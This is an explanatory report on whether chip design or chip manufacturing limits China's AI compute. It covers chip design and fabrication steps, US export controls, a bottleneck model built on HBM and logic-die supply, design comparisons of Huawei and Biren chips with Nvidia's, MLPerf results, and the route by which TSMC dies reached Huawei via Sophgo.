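# Chip design and chip manufacturing as limits on frontier AI in China

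## How AI chips are designed and made, and when a constraint binds

AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable models use tens of thousands of them. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Several Chinese companies also design AI chips, led by Huawei, whose subsidiary HiSilicon develops the Ascend line. US export controls have barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Because each Ascend chip is also slower, the total computing power of Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

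China's shortage of AI chips may exist because its engineers can't design chips as good as Nvidia's. Or their designs may be good enough, but the factories available to them make too few chips, with transistors that are too large. Telling which explanation is right requires some knowledge of how chips are designed and made, and who does each step.

### From architecture to software

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia does only the design itself. It owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Huawei also relies on outside foundries for its Ascend chips. The table follows Grunewald and Phenicie and Epoch AI, and lists memory and software as separate steps.

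| Step | Nvidia chip | Huawei Ascend chip |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, circuits, layout | Nvidia | HiSilicon |
| Fabrication of the logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC for dies found in the Ascend 910C of 2025; mainly SMIC (China) for the Ascend 950 of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C; increasingly CXMT and the smaller XMC (China) |
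| Packaging | TSMC | Outside packaging companies |
| Software | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |

Work on a chip begins with its architecture. Engineers decide how many arithmetic units it will have, which number formats they will use, and how data will reach them. Much of the progress in AI chips comes from this step. Grunewald and Phenicie cite Nvidia's estimate that, over a decade, smaller transistors made its chips 2.5 times faster at running AI models, while changes in architecture made them 400 times faster. Much of the gain from architecture came from calculating with less precise numbers. A rough estimate that holds the number format fixed still gives a larger gain from architecture (7.2 times) than from smaller transistors (4.9 times).

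Next, the engineers turn the architecture into a detailed model of the circuit's logic. They design some blocks themselves and license other ready-made blocks, called IP cores, from vendors such as the British company Arm. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the model into a physical layout that specifies the position of every transistor and wire. It also simulates the circuit and checks it for errors before manufacturing begins. Cadence, Synopsys and the German-owned Siemens EDA, all headquartered in the United States, dominate the EDA market. In 2023, Grunewald and Phenicie wrote that Chinese AI chip designers probably relied on foreign EDA software and IP cores, and that both can sometimes be pirated.

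Even at the design stage, a chip's layout depends on the factory that will make it. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a package of data about one of its manufacturing processes, and engineers lay out the chip for that process. A designer that loses its foundry therefore loses its place in the production queue and must also rework the layout for another foundry's process. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google put successive generations of its own AI chip into service at intervals of 15 to 27 months.

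The foundry uses the design files to make photomasks, which work somewhat like stencils. It coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this for layer after layer, in hundreds of steps. The finished wafer is full of identical circuits and is cut into separate pieces of silicon, called dies.

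Foundries sort their processes into generations, or process nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm". These names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. The difference comes mainly from lithography, the step that uses light to print patterns on the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export restrictions have kept them out of China. SMIC uses an older type of machine and makes fine patterns by exposing a layer several times, which slows production, raises costs and increases the risk of errors.

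Not every die works. The share that does is the yield. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield shrinks exponentially with the area of the die:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 per cent on a phone chip of 137 mm² would yield 12 per cent on an AI die of 800 mm². HiSilicon's choice of die sizes is consistent with this formula. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of about 18 per cent for the larger die and 35 per cent for the smaller one. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore provide more than three times as many good dies and about twice as much working silicon. SMIC's real defect rate may differ, but smaller dies yield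 better at any rate above zero.

A logic die can calculate only as fast as data reach it. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic and exchange data with it over thousands of tiny wires. HBM makers face separate manufacturing problems because they have to thin, align and join the dies in each stack. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, was only beginning to raise its HBM output at the start of 2026.

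Packaging companies join logic dies and memory stacks by setting them on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense wiring. A logic die can't be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. A failure at this stage also wastes the good parts inside the package. Epoch AI counts packaging among China's relative strengths and names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, though in 2023 Grunewald and Phenicie described Taiwanese companies as dominant in advanced packaging.

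A finished chip reaches its advertised speed only if software keeps its arithmetic units busy. The software has to divide a model among many chips, move data before it is needed, and carry out communication and calculation at the same time. In measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 units of text per second per chip under one software framework and 9,228 under another. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI rates it as far less mature than CUDA.

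### Know-how, foreign designs and foreign production

People who say China is behind in AI chips may mean that its engineers lack know-how, that it depends on foreign designs, or that it depends on foreign factories, equipment and memory. Each claim requires different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

If Chinese engineers lacked design know-how, they would produce a clearly worse chip than Nvidia even with the same foundry, software and memory. This can be tested by comparing chips made on comparable processes, but not by looking at sales figures or production counts. Grunewald and Phenicie judged two Chinese designs, Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 and Biren's BR100 of 2022, competitive in some respects with Nvidia's A100, which is some early evidence against a lack of know-how. Both chips were made in foreign foundries, so they also show a dependence on foreign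 production.

In the wide sense, China depends on foreign designs when its developers train models on Nvidia chips. In the narrow sense, it depends on them when a Chinese company's chip contains IP cores from abroad or was designed with American software. Neither kind of dependence implies that Chinese chip designers lack skill. Designers in other countries also license cores to save work, and a developer may buy Nvidia chips because Huawei cannot deliver enough of its own.

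Nvidia also depends on foreign production. Its logic dies come from Taiwan, where TSMC prints the finest patterns with Dutch machines, and most of its memory suppliers are South Korean. Such dependence does little harm while the suppliers are free to sell. Huawei's position is different because the US government has cut it off, one by one, from suppliers that Nvidia can still use.

### Which step each US control affects

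The main legal instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. A foundry in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence to deliver a chip to a Chinese customer.

- **15 May 2020: Huawei's designs and its foundries.** The rule in the Federal Register (2020) covers chip designs that Huawei produces with specified software, EDA programs included. It also covers chips that a foreign factory makes to a Huawei design, if the essential equipment derives from American technology. Foundries could deliver chips already in production until 14 September 2020.
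- **17 August 2020: components from other designers.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to transactions in which Huawei is buyer, consignee or end user. Huawei's own authorship of the design no longer mattered, so the rule could reach standard parts such as memory.
- **7 October 2022: finished AI chips, foundries and equipment.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires licences for the export of advanced AI chips to China, for specified chip-making equipment, and for support by US persons to advanced chip production there. New foreign direct product rules reach chips from foundries abroad. The provisions took effect in stages until 21 October.
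- **17 October 2023: the same steps, with wider coverage.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on manufacturing equipment revised the controls of the year before. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain, the revision took in the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down slightly for the Chinese market, and supplies for extreme ultraviolet lithography such as photoresist and mask-making tools.
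- **December 2024: memory.** The United States put HBM under export control, as McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes. The control applies to HBM as a separate good.
- **January 2025: foreign foundries again.** Foundries have to presume that an advanced logic chip for an outside designer falls under the AI chip controls unless the order meets conditions for an exemption.

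Most of these measures target production, but one clause of the 2022 rule also affects design. A company headquartered in China needs an American licence to export the technology for producing an advanced AI chip if it developed that technology with certain software under US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by citing the risk that Chinese-designed chips would return to China and be used by its military. American officials evidently thought Chinese companies could produce designs worth restricting, though the precaution doesn't show how good those designs were.

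### A small model of usable compute

An input is a binding constraint if more of it, with all else held fixed, would raise output. The output here is the computing power that Chinese developers can use. For one type of chip,

C = N × s × u

where N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each, and u the share of that peak which real work achieves. The number of chips depends on several supplies at once:

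N = min(L / l, M / m, P)

L is the supply of good logic dies, and l is the number of dies in one chip. M is the supply of memory stacks, and m is the number of stacks in one chip. P is the number of chips that the packaging plants can assemble. The formula takes the smallest of the three terms because extra logic dies cannot make up for missing memory.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit chip output even when logic dies are plentiful. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis assessment that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. At two dies per chip, Huawei would have had enough dies for up to 750,000 chips, so on these figures another million dies would not have increased output. The forecast is doubtful as a count of Huawei's production, since Epoch AI later put the 2025 total at 800,000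 chips.

Speed and utilization are outside the minimum, so if engineers raise either by 10 per cent without using more parts per chip, C rises by 10 per cent, whichever part is scarce. By the strict definition, design therefore always binds a little, and finding that better chips would help Chinese developers does not show how much design limits them. That depends on how large an improvement is within reach and how it compares with the gain from more of the scarcest part.

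The stock of foreign memory that Chinese companies built up before the control of December 2024 serves as a worked example. It held about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and so uses eight of them. If every stack went into a 910C, the stock would allow

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips.

These chips need about 3.25 million logic dies. If the foundries deliver 5 million, the other 1.75 million go unused and C does not change. A further million memory stacks, by contrast, would allow 125,000 more chips. Packaging losses lower the total. At the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, about 1.3 million working chips remain.

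Design can also change the minimum itself, because the designer chooses l, m and the size of the die. As long as memory is the scarcest part, N equals M / m, and the model becomes

C = M × (s / m) × u.

The designer then aims for the most useful speed per memory stack, and the best chip by that measure may not be the fastest one. If the 910C used six stacks instead of eight, the same stock of memory would be enough for 2.17 million chips, a third more. Each chip would spend more time waiting for data because it has less memory and bandwidth, and the change is worthwhile only if each keeps more than three quarters of its former useful speed. It also requires 4.33 million logic dies. If the foundries can supply only 3.5 million, the shortage of logic dies limits output to 1.75 million chips and most of the gain disappears. Epoch AI sees the same limit for Huawei, where using memory more sparingly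 could move the bottleneck to SMIC's wafer output.

Huawei has already designed around the HBM shortage. Its Ascend 950PR likely replaces HBM with a more plentiful type of memory that has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Huawei intends the chip for prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, which depends more on computation than on memory bandwidth. Half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are of this type. A count of HBM stacks would miss these chips, so whether a memory shortage limits supply depends on the chip's design and use.

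Estimates of total computing power usually cover N × s and leave out u. Analysts express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, and add up these H100-equivalents. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, a ratio of about 26. Nvidia makes roughly four times as many chips, and its average chip is six to seven times as fast. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia with its present mix, Nvidia's total would still be six to seven times as large.

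Design accounts for only part of that remainder. Peak speed depends on the arithmetic units, clock rate and data paths, which engineers choose, but also on how many transistors the foundry can fit into a square millimetre and how large a die it can make at a tolerable yield. HiSilicon chose smaller dies for the 950, probably because SMIC's yields forced it to. Measuring how much of the difference in speed is due to design requires comparing Chinese and American chips made with processes of similar quality.

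## Chinese and Nvidia designs on comparable manufacturing processes

Between 2019 and 2022, TSMC made AI chips for Huawei, Biren and Nvidia on closely related 7 nm processes. The transistors were nearly the same in size, speed and power consumption, so most of the differences between the companies' chips come from design.

Speed alone doesn't show which design is better, because a company can make a chip faster by using more silicon or raising its power limit. Speed per watt and per square millimetre correct for this imperfectly. Designers make different trade-offs on purpose, and a chip that does only AI arithmetic can devote nearly all its area to it. A Chinese lead on these measures would therefore not prove that Chinese designers are more skilled.

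### The Chinese design companies

HiSilicon, which Huawei founded in 2004, became known for the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. By 2020 it was also designing Kunpeng server processors and Ascend AI chips. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, credit Huawei with the first chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process and judge that Huawei was slightly ahead of Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, before it lost access to TSMC. They write that 190 million Huawei phone processors a year then disappeared from the market. The first customer on a new process can't copy what earlier customers did, so HiSilicon must have been able to work closely with a foundry on an immature technology.

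Cambricon, founded in 2016, grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its founders had worked on the DianNao papers, a series begun in 2014 on processors built only for neural networks. HiSilicon used Cambricon's AI circuits in a 2017 phone chip and had its own two years later. Huawei's *DaVinci* slides (2020) list a small version of HiSilicon's Da Vinci core in the Kirin 990 phone chip.

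Biren started in Shanghai in 2019, and many of its designers came from Nvidia's office in the city, according to Patel and colleagues. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads in 2020 to design graphics processors. T-Head is the chip subsidiary of the internet company Alibaba. Some of China's design skill therefore came from an American employer, and the engineers would keep that skill even if they lost access to foundries.

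Huawei and Biren both presented their AI chips at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, in enough detail to compare them with Nvidia's.

### How the Ascend 910 multiplies matrices

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The Ascend 910 does this with 32 Da Vinci cores, whose architecture TechInsights attributes to HiSilicon. Liao, Tu and colleagues described the core at Hot Chips in *DaVinci* (2019) and presented the architecture at a peer-reviewed IEEE symposium in *Ascend* (2021).

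Each core has three arithmetic units. The scalar unit handles one number at a time, the vector unit handles a row of numbers, and the matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, handles two blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. Multiplying two such blocks takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, and the cube has a multiplier for each. This design reduces the data the core must load per multiplication. The two blocks contain 512 numbers, so the core does eight multiplications for every number it loads, whereas a vector unit that multiplies two rows element by element does only half a multiplication per number. The advantage grows with larger blocks, because doubling a block's width requires eight times as many multiplications but only four times as much data.

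A large multiplication runs through the core in five steps:

1. The core copies parts of both matrices from the chip's shared cache or from the high-bandwidth memory into its L1 buffer, which holds one megabyte. Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, describes this buffer as space for data that the core uses repeatedly.
2. A transfer engine puts the data in the right order and loads them into two buffers of 64 kilobytes, one for each matrix. For image models it also rearranges the picture so that the core can process it as a matrix.
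3. The cube takes a block from each buffer and multiplies them. It can start on a new pair in every clock cycle.
4. An accumulator adds the result to the sum from earlier pairs and keeps the running total in a third buffer of 256 kilobytes.
5. When a block of the answer is complete, the vector unit converts it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, applies the simple functions that neural networks use between multiplications, and writes it to another buffer, ready for the next layer.

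The scalar unit runs the program. It counts loops, works out memory addresses and sends instructions to separate queues for the transfer engine, the vector unit and the cube. These three can work at the same time, and synchronization signals keep the cube from starting before its data arrive.

The chip has 32 cores with 4,096 multipliers each. Engineers count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations, so the chip can do 262,144 operations per cycle. At just under one billion cycles per second, its peak speed is 256 trillion floating-point operations per second (256 TFLOPS), which matches Huawei's figure.

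How close the chip gets to its peak speed depends on the task. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices requires 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 block multiplications, or 8,192 per core, which take at least 8 microseconds. Moving both matrices and the result between the chip and its memory takes about 5 microseconds at 1.2 terabytes per second, so the cores can stay busy if they calculate and load data at the same time. With 512 by 512 matrices, the calculation takes about 1.0 microseconds and the data movement about 1.3, so the cores have to wait for data.

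Liao and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty of the design. They estimate that the arithmetic units can use data about 2,000 times as fast as the high-bandwidth memory delivers it, so the buffers have to supply the same data repeatedly. The compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, has to choose among millions of ways to divide up the work. The engineers also measured how much matrix and vector work the layers of three common networks require and sized the units to match, since the cube would have to wait for a vector unit that was too small.

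Huawei compared a Da Vinci core with a block from a graphics processor, after converting both areas to the same 12 nm process. The core took up 13.2 mm² and reached 8 TFLOPS, while the graphics block took up 5.2 mm² and reached 1.7 TFLOPS. The Da Vinci core delivered about 1.9 times as many TFLOPS per square millimetre. These figures are Huawei's own and leave out the rest of both chips, but an advantage for the Da Vinci core is plausible because HiSilicon did not need to support graphics.

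### Speed per watt and per square millimetre

The speeds, power limits and bandwidths in the table come from Blablová and Rahman's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Liao and colleagues give the die areas of the 910, and Hong and Xu's *壁仞TM BR100 GPGPU* (2022) gives the area of the BR100. Nvidia's die areas are the company's published figures. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Biren's New GPUs Have 77 Billion Transistors* lists both the BR100 and the A100 on TSMC's N7 process.

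| Chip | Year | Process | Logic die area (mm²) | 16-bit peak speed (TFLOPS) | Power (W) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | TSMC 12 nm | 815 | 125 | 300 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC 7 nm+ | 456, plus 168 for input and output | 256 | 310 | 1,280 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | TSMC 7 nm | 826 | 312 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 7 nm class | about 665 (inferred) | 376 | 400 | 1,600 |
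| Biren BR100 | 2022 | TSMC 7 nm | 1,074 (two dies) | 1,024 | 550 | 1,640 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4N | 814 | 989 | 700 | 3,300 |

The entries for the 910B are less certain than the rest. The die area is taken from one of the two logic dies in the later Ascend 910C, which has twice the 910B's peak speed and so probably combines two 910B dies. Both SMIC and TSMC appear to have made dies for the 910B, and their 7 nm processes are similar but not identical.

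Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero. The table leaves out that bonus. Dividing speed by power, area and bandwidth gives:

| Chip | TFLOPS per watt | TFLOPS per mm² | Operations per byte of memory traffic at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 139 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 0.83 | 0.41 (0.56 without the input-output die) | 200 |
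| Nvidia A100 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 208 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.94 | about 0.57 | 235 |
| Biren BR100 | 1.86 | 0.95 | 624 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 300 |

When Huawei launched the 910, Nvidia's best AI chip was the V100. At Hot Chips, Liao and colleagues compared the 910's 256 TFLOPS on 182.4 mm² with the V100's 120 TFLOPS on 416 mm², which gives the 910 nearly five times the speed per unit area. But they counted only part of each chip, and the ratio falls to 2.7 with whole dies, including the 910's input-output die. The V100 was also made on an older process with larger transistors, so this comparison can't separate design from manufacturing.

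The A100 is a better match for the 910, and the two chips are about equally efficient. At 310 watts, the 910 delivers 6 per cent more performance per watt than the A100. But Huawei has given the 910's power as both 300 watts and up to 350 watts, and at 350 watts it delivers 6 per cent less. The 910 also delivers 9 per cent more performance per square millimetre, counting its separate input-output die. That die should be included because Nvidia puts the same circuits on the A100's main die. However, the 910 had a slightly better manufacturing process, which used extreme ultraviolet light for some layers and fitted slightly more transistors into the same area. If that advantage was worth even 10 per cent, it would cancel out the 910's lead.

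A tie is still evidence against the view that Chinese engineers lacked design know-how in 2019, because HiSilicon matched the A100 on these measures a year before Nvidia released it. However, the 910's arithmetic is more specialized. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that Nvidia's data-centre processors contain features for work unrelated to neural networks, such as genomics and graph analysis. These features take up area without adding to the speeds in the table, so the A100's designers achieved the same density on a chip that can do more.

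Huawei's 910B delivers 20 per cent more performance per watt than the A100 and about 50 per cent more per square millimetre. The lead per area depends on an inferred die size, and it shrinks if the 910B has a separate input-output die, as its predecessor does. Huawei also released the 910B two years after the A100 came out.

### Why the BR100 looks so fast

Biren's BR100 is made on the same process as Nvidia's A100 but has 3.3 times the peak speed, 2.4 times the speed per watt and 2.5 times the speed per square millimetre. Its matrix units contain 524,288 multipliers for 16-bit numbers, four times as many as Huawei's Ascend 910. According to Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022), the BR100 runs at 1 GHz, about the same clock rate as the Ascend 910, so its theoretical peak speed is four times as high.

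Biren spread these multipliers over two dies of 537 mm² each because a single die of twice that area would be too large to make. Hong and Xu claim that the two-die design gave 30 per cent more performance and 20 per cent better yield than one large die. Biren could also sell a cheaper chip, the BR104, with only one of the dies.

Part of the BR100's advantage over the A100 comes from leaving out support for 64-bit calculations, which Nvidia's chip includes. Scientific simulations need these calculations, but AI models don't. AIwire's *Chinese Startup Biren Details BR100 GPU* (2022) reports that Biren's president, Lingjie Xu, said at Hot Chips that the company dropped the format to save chip area for its target markets.

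The comparison with the A100 also favours Biren because the A100 was already two years old. Nvidia announced the H100 in the same year as the BR100, and those two chips are much closer. The BR100 has 77 billion transistors and reaches 13.3 TFLOPS per billion, while the H100 has 80 billion and reaches 12.4. The A100 reaches only 5.8, so Nvidia had made most of the same improvement by 2022. The H100 also fits its transistors into a quarter less area because it uses a newer process, so that part of its lead comes from TSMC's manufacturing.

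The BR100 has 3.3 times the arithmetic speed of the A100 but only 9 per cent more memory bandwidth, so to run at its peak it has to do 624 operations for every byte it fetches, against 208 for the A100. Biren tried to compensate by putting more than 300 megabytes of memory on the dies, which helps when a program uses the same data many times. The BR100 would still have little advantage over the A100 when a large language model writes its answer word by word, because the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory for each word.

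Analysts disagree about how original the BR100's design was. Chips and Cheese found it structured very differently from AMD's and Nvidia's graphics processors, perhaps because it doesn't descend from a graphics chip. Patel and colleagues called the architecture good but very reminiscent of Nvidia's. Both descriptions have some basis. Biren's general-purpose units run the same instruction on many pieces of data in parallel threads, much as Nvidia's do, while its matrix units work together in larger groups. A borrowed structure would weaken the case for Chinese originality, but Biren would still have shown that it could turn that structure into a working 7 nm chip.

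### Biren's chip in MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of speed tests run by the industry group MLCommons. In its closed division, all participants must run mathematically equivalent models, so nobody can win by simplifying the task. Biren's first results appeared in September 2022, in version 2.1 of the tests for inference, which means running a model that is already trained.

Grunewald and Phenicie cite a Biren server that handled 14,000 language-model queries per second, while servers with Nvidia's A100 handled 12,000 to 19,000. Biren tested its smaller BR104, which has one die and half the peak speed of the BR100, so these totals can't be compared directly with the BR100's 3.3 to 1 advantage over the A100 in peak speed. The totals also depend on how many chips each server holds, which the comparison doesn't give.

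Biren's own entry had eight BR104 cards, according to the company's statement in *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (Russell, 2022). The server manufacturer Inspur entered a machine with four. Many of the A100 servers in the same round had eight chips, but one that Inspur advertised had room for 24 and answered 75,000 questions per second.

The test mode also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* explains that queries arrive in bursts in server mode, while in offline mode the machine receives all the data at once, so it runs faster. Biren reported 22,100 samples per second offline for its eight cards. The 14,000 queries are probably the same machine's result in server mode, because participants usually counted queries in server mode and samples offline, and four cards would have reached only about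 11,000 even offline.

The image-classification test ResNet-50 allows a cleaner comparison. Eight BR104 cards classified 424,600 images per second offline. Lenovo's *Marching on with MLPerf* reports 318,162 for a server with eight A100 plug-in cards. Per chip, the BR104 was 1.33 times as fast as the A100. Its peak speed is 1.64 times the A100's in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so Biren's chip achieved a smaller share of its peak speed, about four fifths of the share Nvidia's achieved.

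For the language model, BERT, the available figures are less directly comparable, so the A100's speed has to be estimated. Alibaba reported 107,060 queries per second for 32 A100s, or about 3,350 each, on a version of the test that requires 99 per cent of the original model's accuracy. Biren entered a stricter version that requires 99.9 per cent. NVIDIA notes that the stricter test had needed 16-bit arithmetic until the H100 introduced a new 8-bit format. Since the A100 is half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, it would process roughly 1,700 queries per second on the stricter test, or 13,400 for eight chips. That is within Grunewald and Phenicie's range and well below Biren's 22,100. The estimate is rough, partly because Alibaba's machines received their queries over a network.

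Independent analysts ranked the chips the same way. Gwennap, in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, found that only the H100 and the BR104 beat the A100, and that the BR104 did so on both tests it entered, with a power limit of 300 watts. It trailed the H100 on both. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* called such a result "quite amazing" for a company's first graphics-type processor.

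However, Biren chose to submit results for two of the six models, while Nvidia submitted results for all six. A young company will naturally enter the tests its software is ready for. BERT is also small, with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Larger models depend more on memory bandwidth and on the links between chips, and the BR104's memory bandwidth is only 819 gigabytes per second, little more than half the A100's.

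The only measurements of the full BR100 are Biren's own. Hong and Xu report that it ran five workloads 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as an A100, with an average of 2.6. This is again about four fifths of its advantage in peak speed. Doubling the BR104's measured lead on ResNet-50 would give 2.7, so the claim is at least consistent with the public test. Tom's Hardware calculated that a chip twice as fast as the BR104 would beat the H100 at image classification.

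Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910 processed 1,802 images per second when training ResNet-50, 1.9 times the 965 it reported for an unnamed "mainstream training chip". If that chip was Nvidia's V100, the Ascend's lead was slightly smaller than its 2.0-to-1 advantage in peak speed. Huawei used its own software on the Ascend and Google's TensorFlow on the other chip, so the test compared software as well as chips.

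### Designs that never reached volume production

In 2022 Biren was still sending samples of the BR104 to its first customers. Demler wrote in *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* that the company expected volume production in the fourth quarter. The American controls of October 2022 came at the start of that quarter. The BR100 was never made in large quantities, and Blablová and Rahman list it as unavailable because of the restrictions on TSMC wafers.

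This sequence fits a manufacturing constraint well, because Biren's design worked in samples before the company lost its foundry. But it also limits what we can learn from the BR100 about Biren's design ability. Engineers often find faults only after customers have run thousands of chips for months, and fixing those faults is part of the designer's work. Biren showed that it could design a chip that runs two benchmarks quickly in an eight-chip server. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips that run reliably together for weeks, and no public result shows the BR100 doing that.

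The 910 and the BR100 also date from a time when 7 nm was at or near the leading edge for AI chips. Nvidia moved to TSMC's 4N process with the H100 and has since moved further, while Chinese companies lost the right to order comparable AI chips. Blablová and Rahman calculate that by 2025 Nvidia's B200 had three times the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The B200 was also made on a newer process, so the gap can't be attributed to design alone.

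HiSilicon's 5 nm phone chip of 2020 is evidence that its engineers could design for a more advanced process. Phone processors, however, are much smaller than AI chips and pose fewer problems of heat, power delivery and communication between dies. Huawei's engineers were thinking about those problems before the company lost access to TSMC. In 2019 Liao and colleagues sketched a future training chip with two large logic dies, extra memory stacked beneath them and twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Building it would have required advanced packaging and a large supply of memory as well as good design, and they warned that heat would limit the performance of the finished system.

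## Huawei's chips before and after it lost access to TSMC

HiSilicon has designed AI chips under three kinds of factory access. Huawei could order freely from TSMC until September 2020, later obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary, and now relies mainly on SMIC. The same company designed all of these chips, so when they change after a switch of factory, manufacturing is the more likely cause. The comparison is still rough, because HiSilicon's engineers gained experience over the same years and customers began to want chips for different AI models.

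### The loss of TSMC

TSMC made the computing die of the first Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The chip's package also held an input-output die, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory and two dummy dies.

Losing TSMC affected Huawei's phone business first. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimate that the American ban led Apple to sell 35 to 45 million more iPhones, worth over $20 billion a year. HiSilicon had a 5 nm phone chip ready in 2020, so Huawei lost these buyers because no foundry could supply it. Its next flagship phone chip, the Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC, arrived in 2023.

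Huawei seemed to recover faster in AI chips. It released the Ascend 910B in 2022, and observers assumed that SMIC made it. A teardown two years later showed that this was at least partly wrong.

### How TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC. heise online's *Surprise* suggested that Huawei might have stored dies since 2020, that TSMC might still be making them, either directly for Huawei or for a third party, or that SMIC might have copied TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone expected. TechInsights had already attributed the Kirin 9000S to SMIC, so it could tell the two foundries' work apart. Huawei and TSMC both said they had done no business with each other since September 2020.

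American rules barred TSMC from supplying chips to Huawei, so an order for Huawei had to carry another company's name. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered dies from TSMC that probably ended up with Huawei, which could package them as Ascend chips. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites unnamed people who said Huawei's die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argued that TSMC should have refused the order because the design was evidently for AI and the customer had its headquarters in China.

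Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to entity list* reports that Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It also links Sophgo to Bitmain, the largest designer of Bitcoin mining chips. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo after the teardown. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or better to China if customers could use them for AI.

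In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Federal Register notice (2025) covers 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, citing their support for the development of advanced computing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the companies were acting "at the behest of Beijing". The evidence linking Sophgo to Huawei's own chip comes instead from the teardown and Reuters' sources.

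The highest estimate of the number of dies is almost 50% above the lowest. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the lowest, more than 2 million. Heim and McGuire both put the number at nearly three million, and McGuire dates production to 2023 and 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives the highest, more than 2.9 million.

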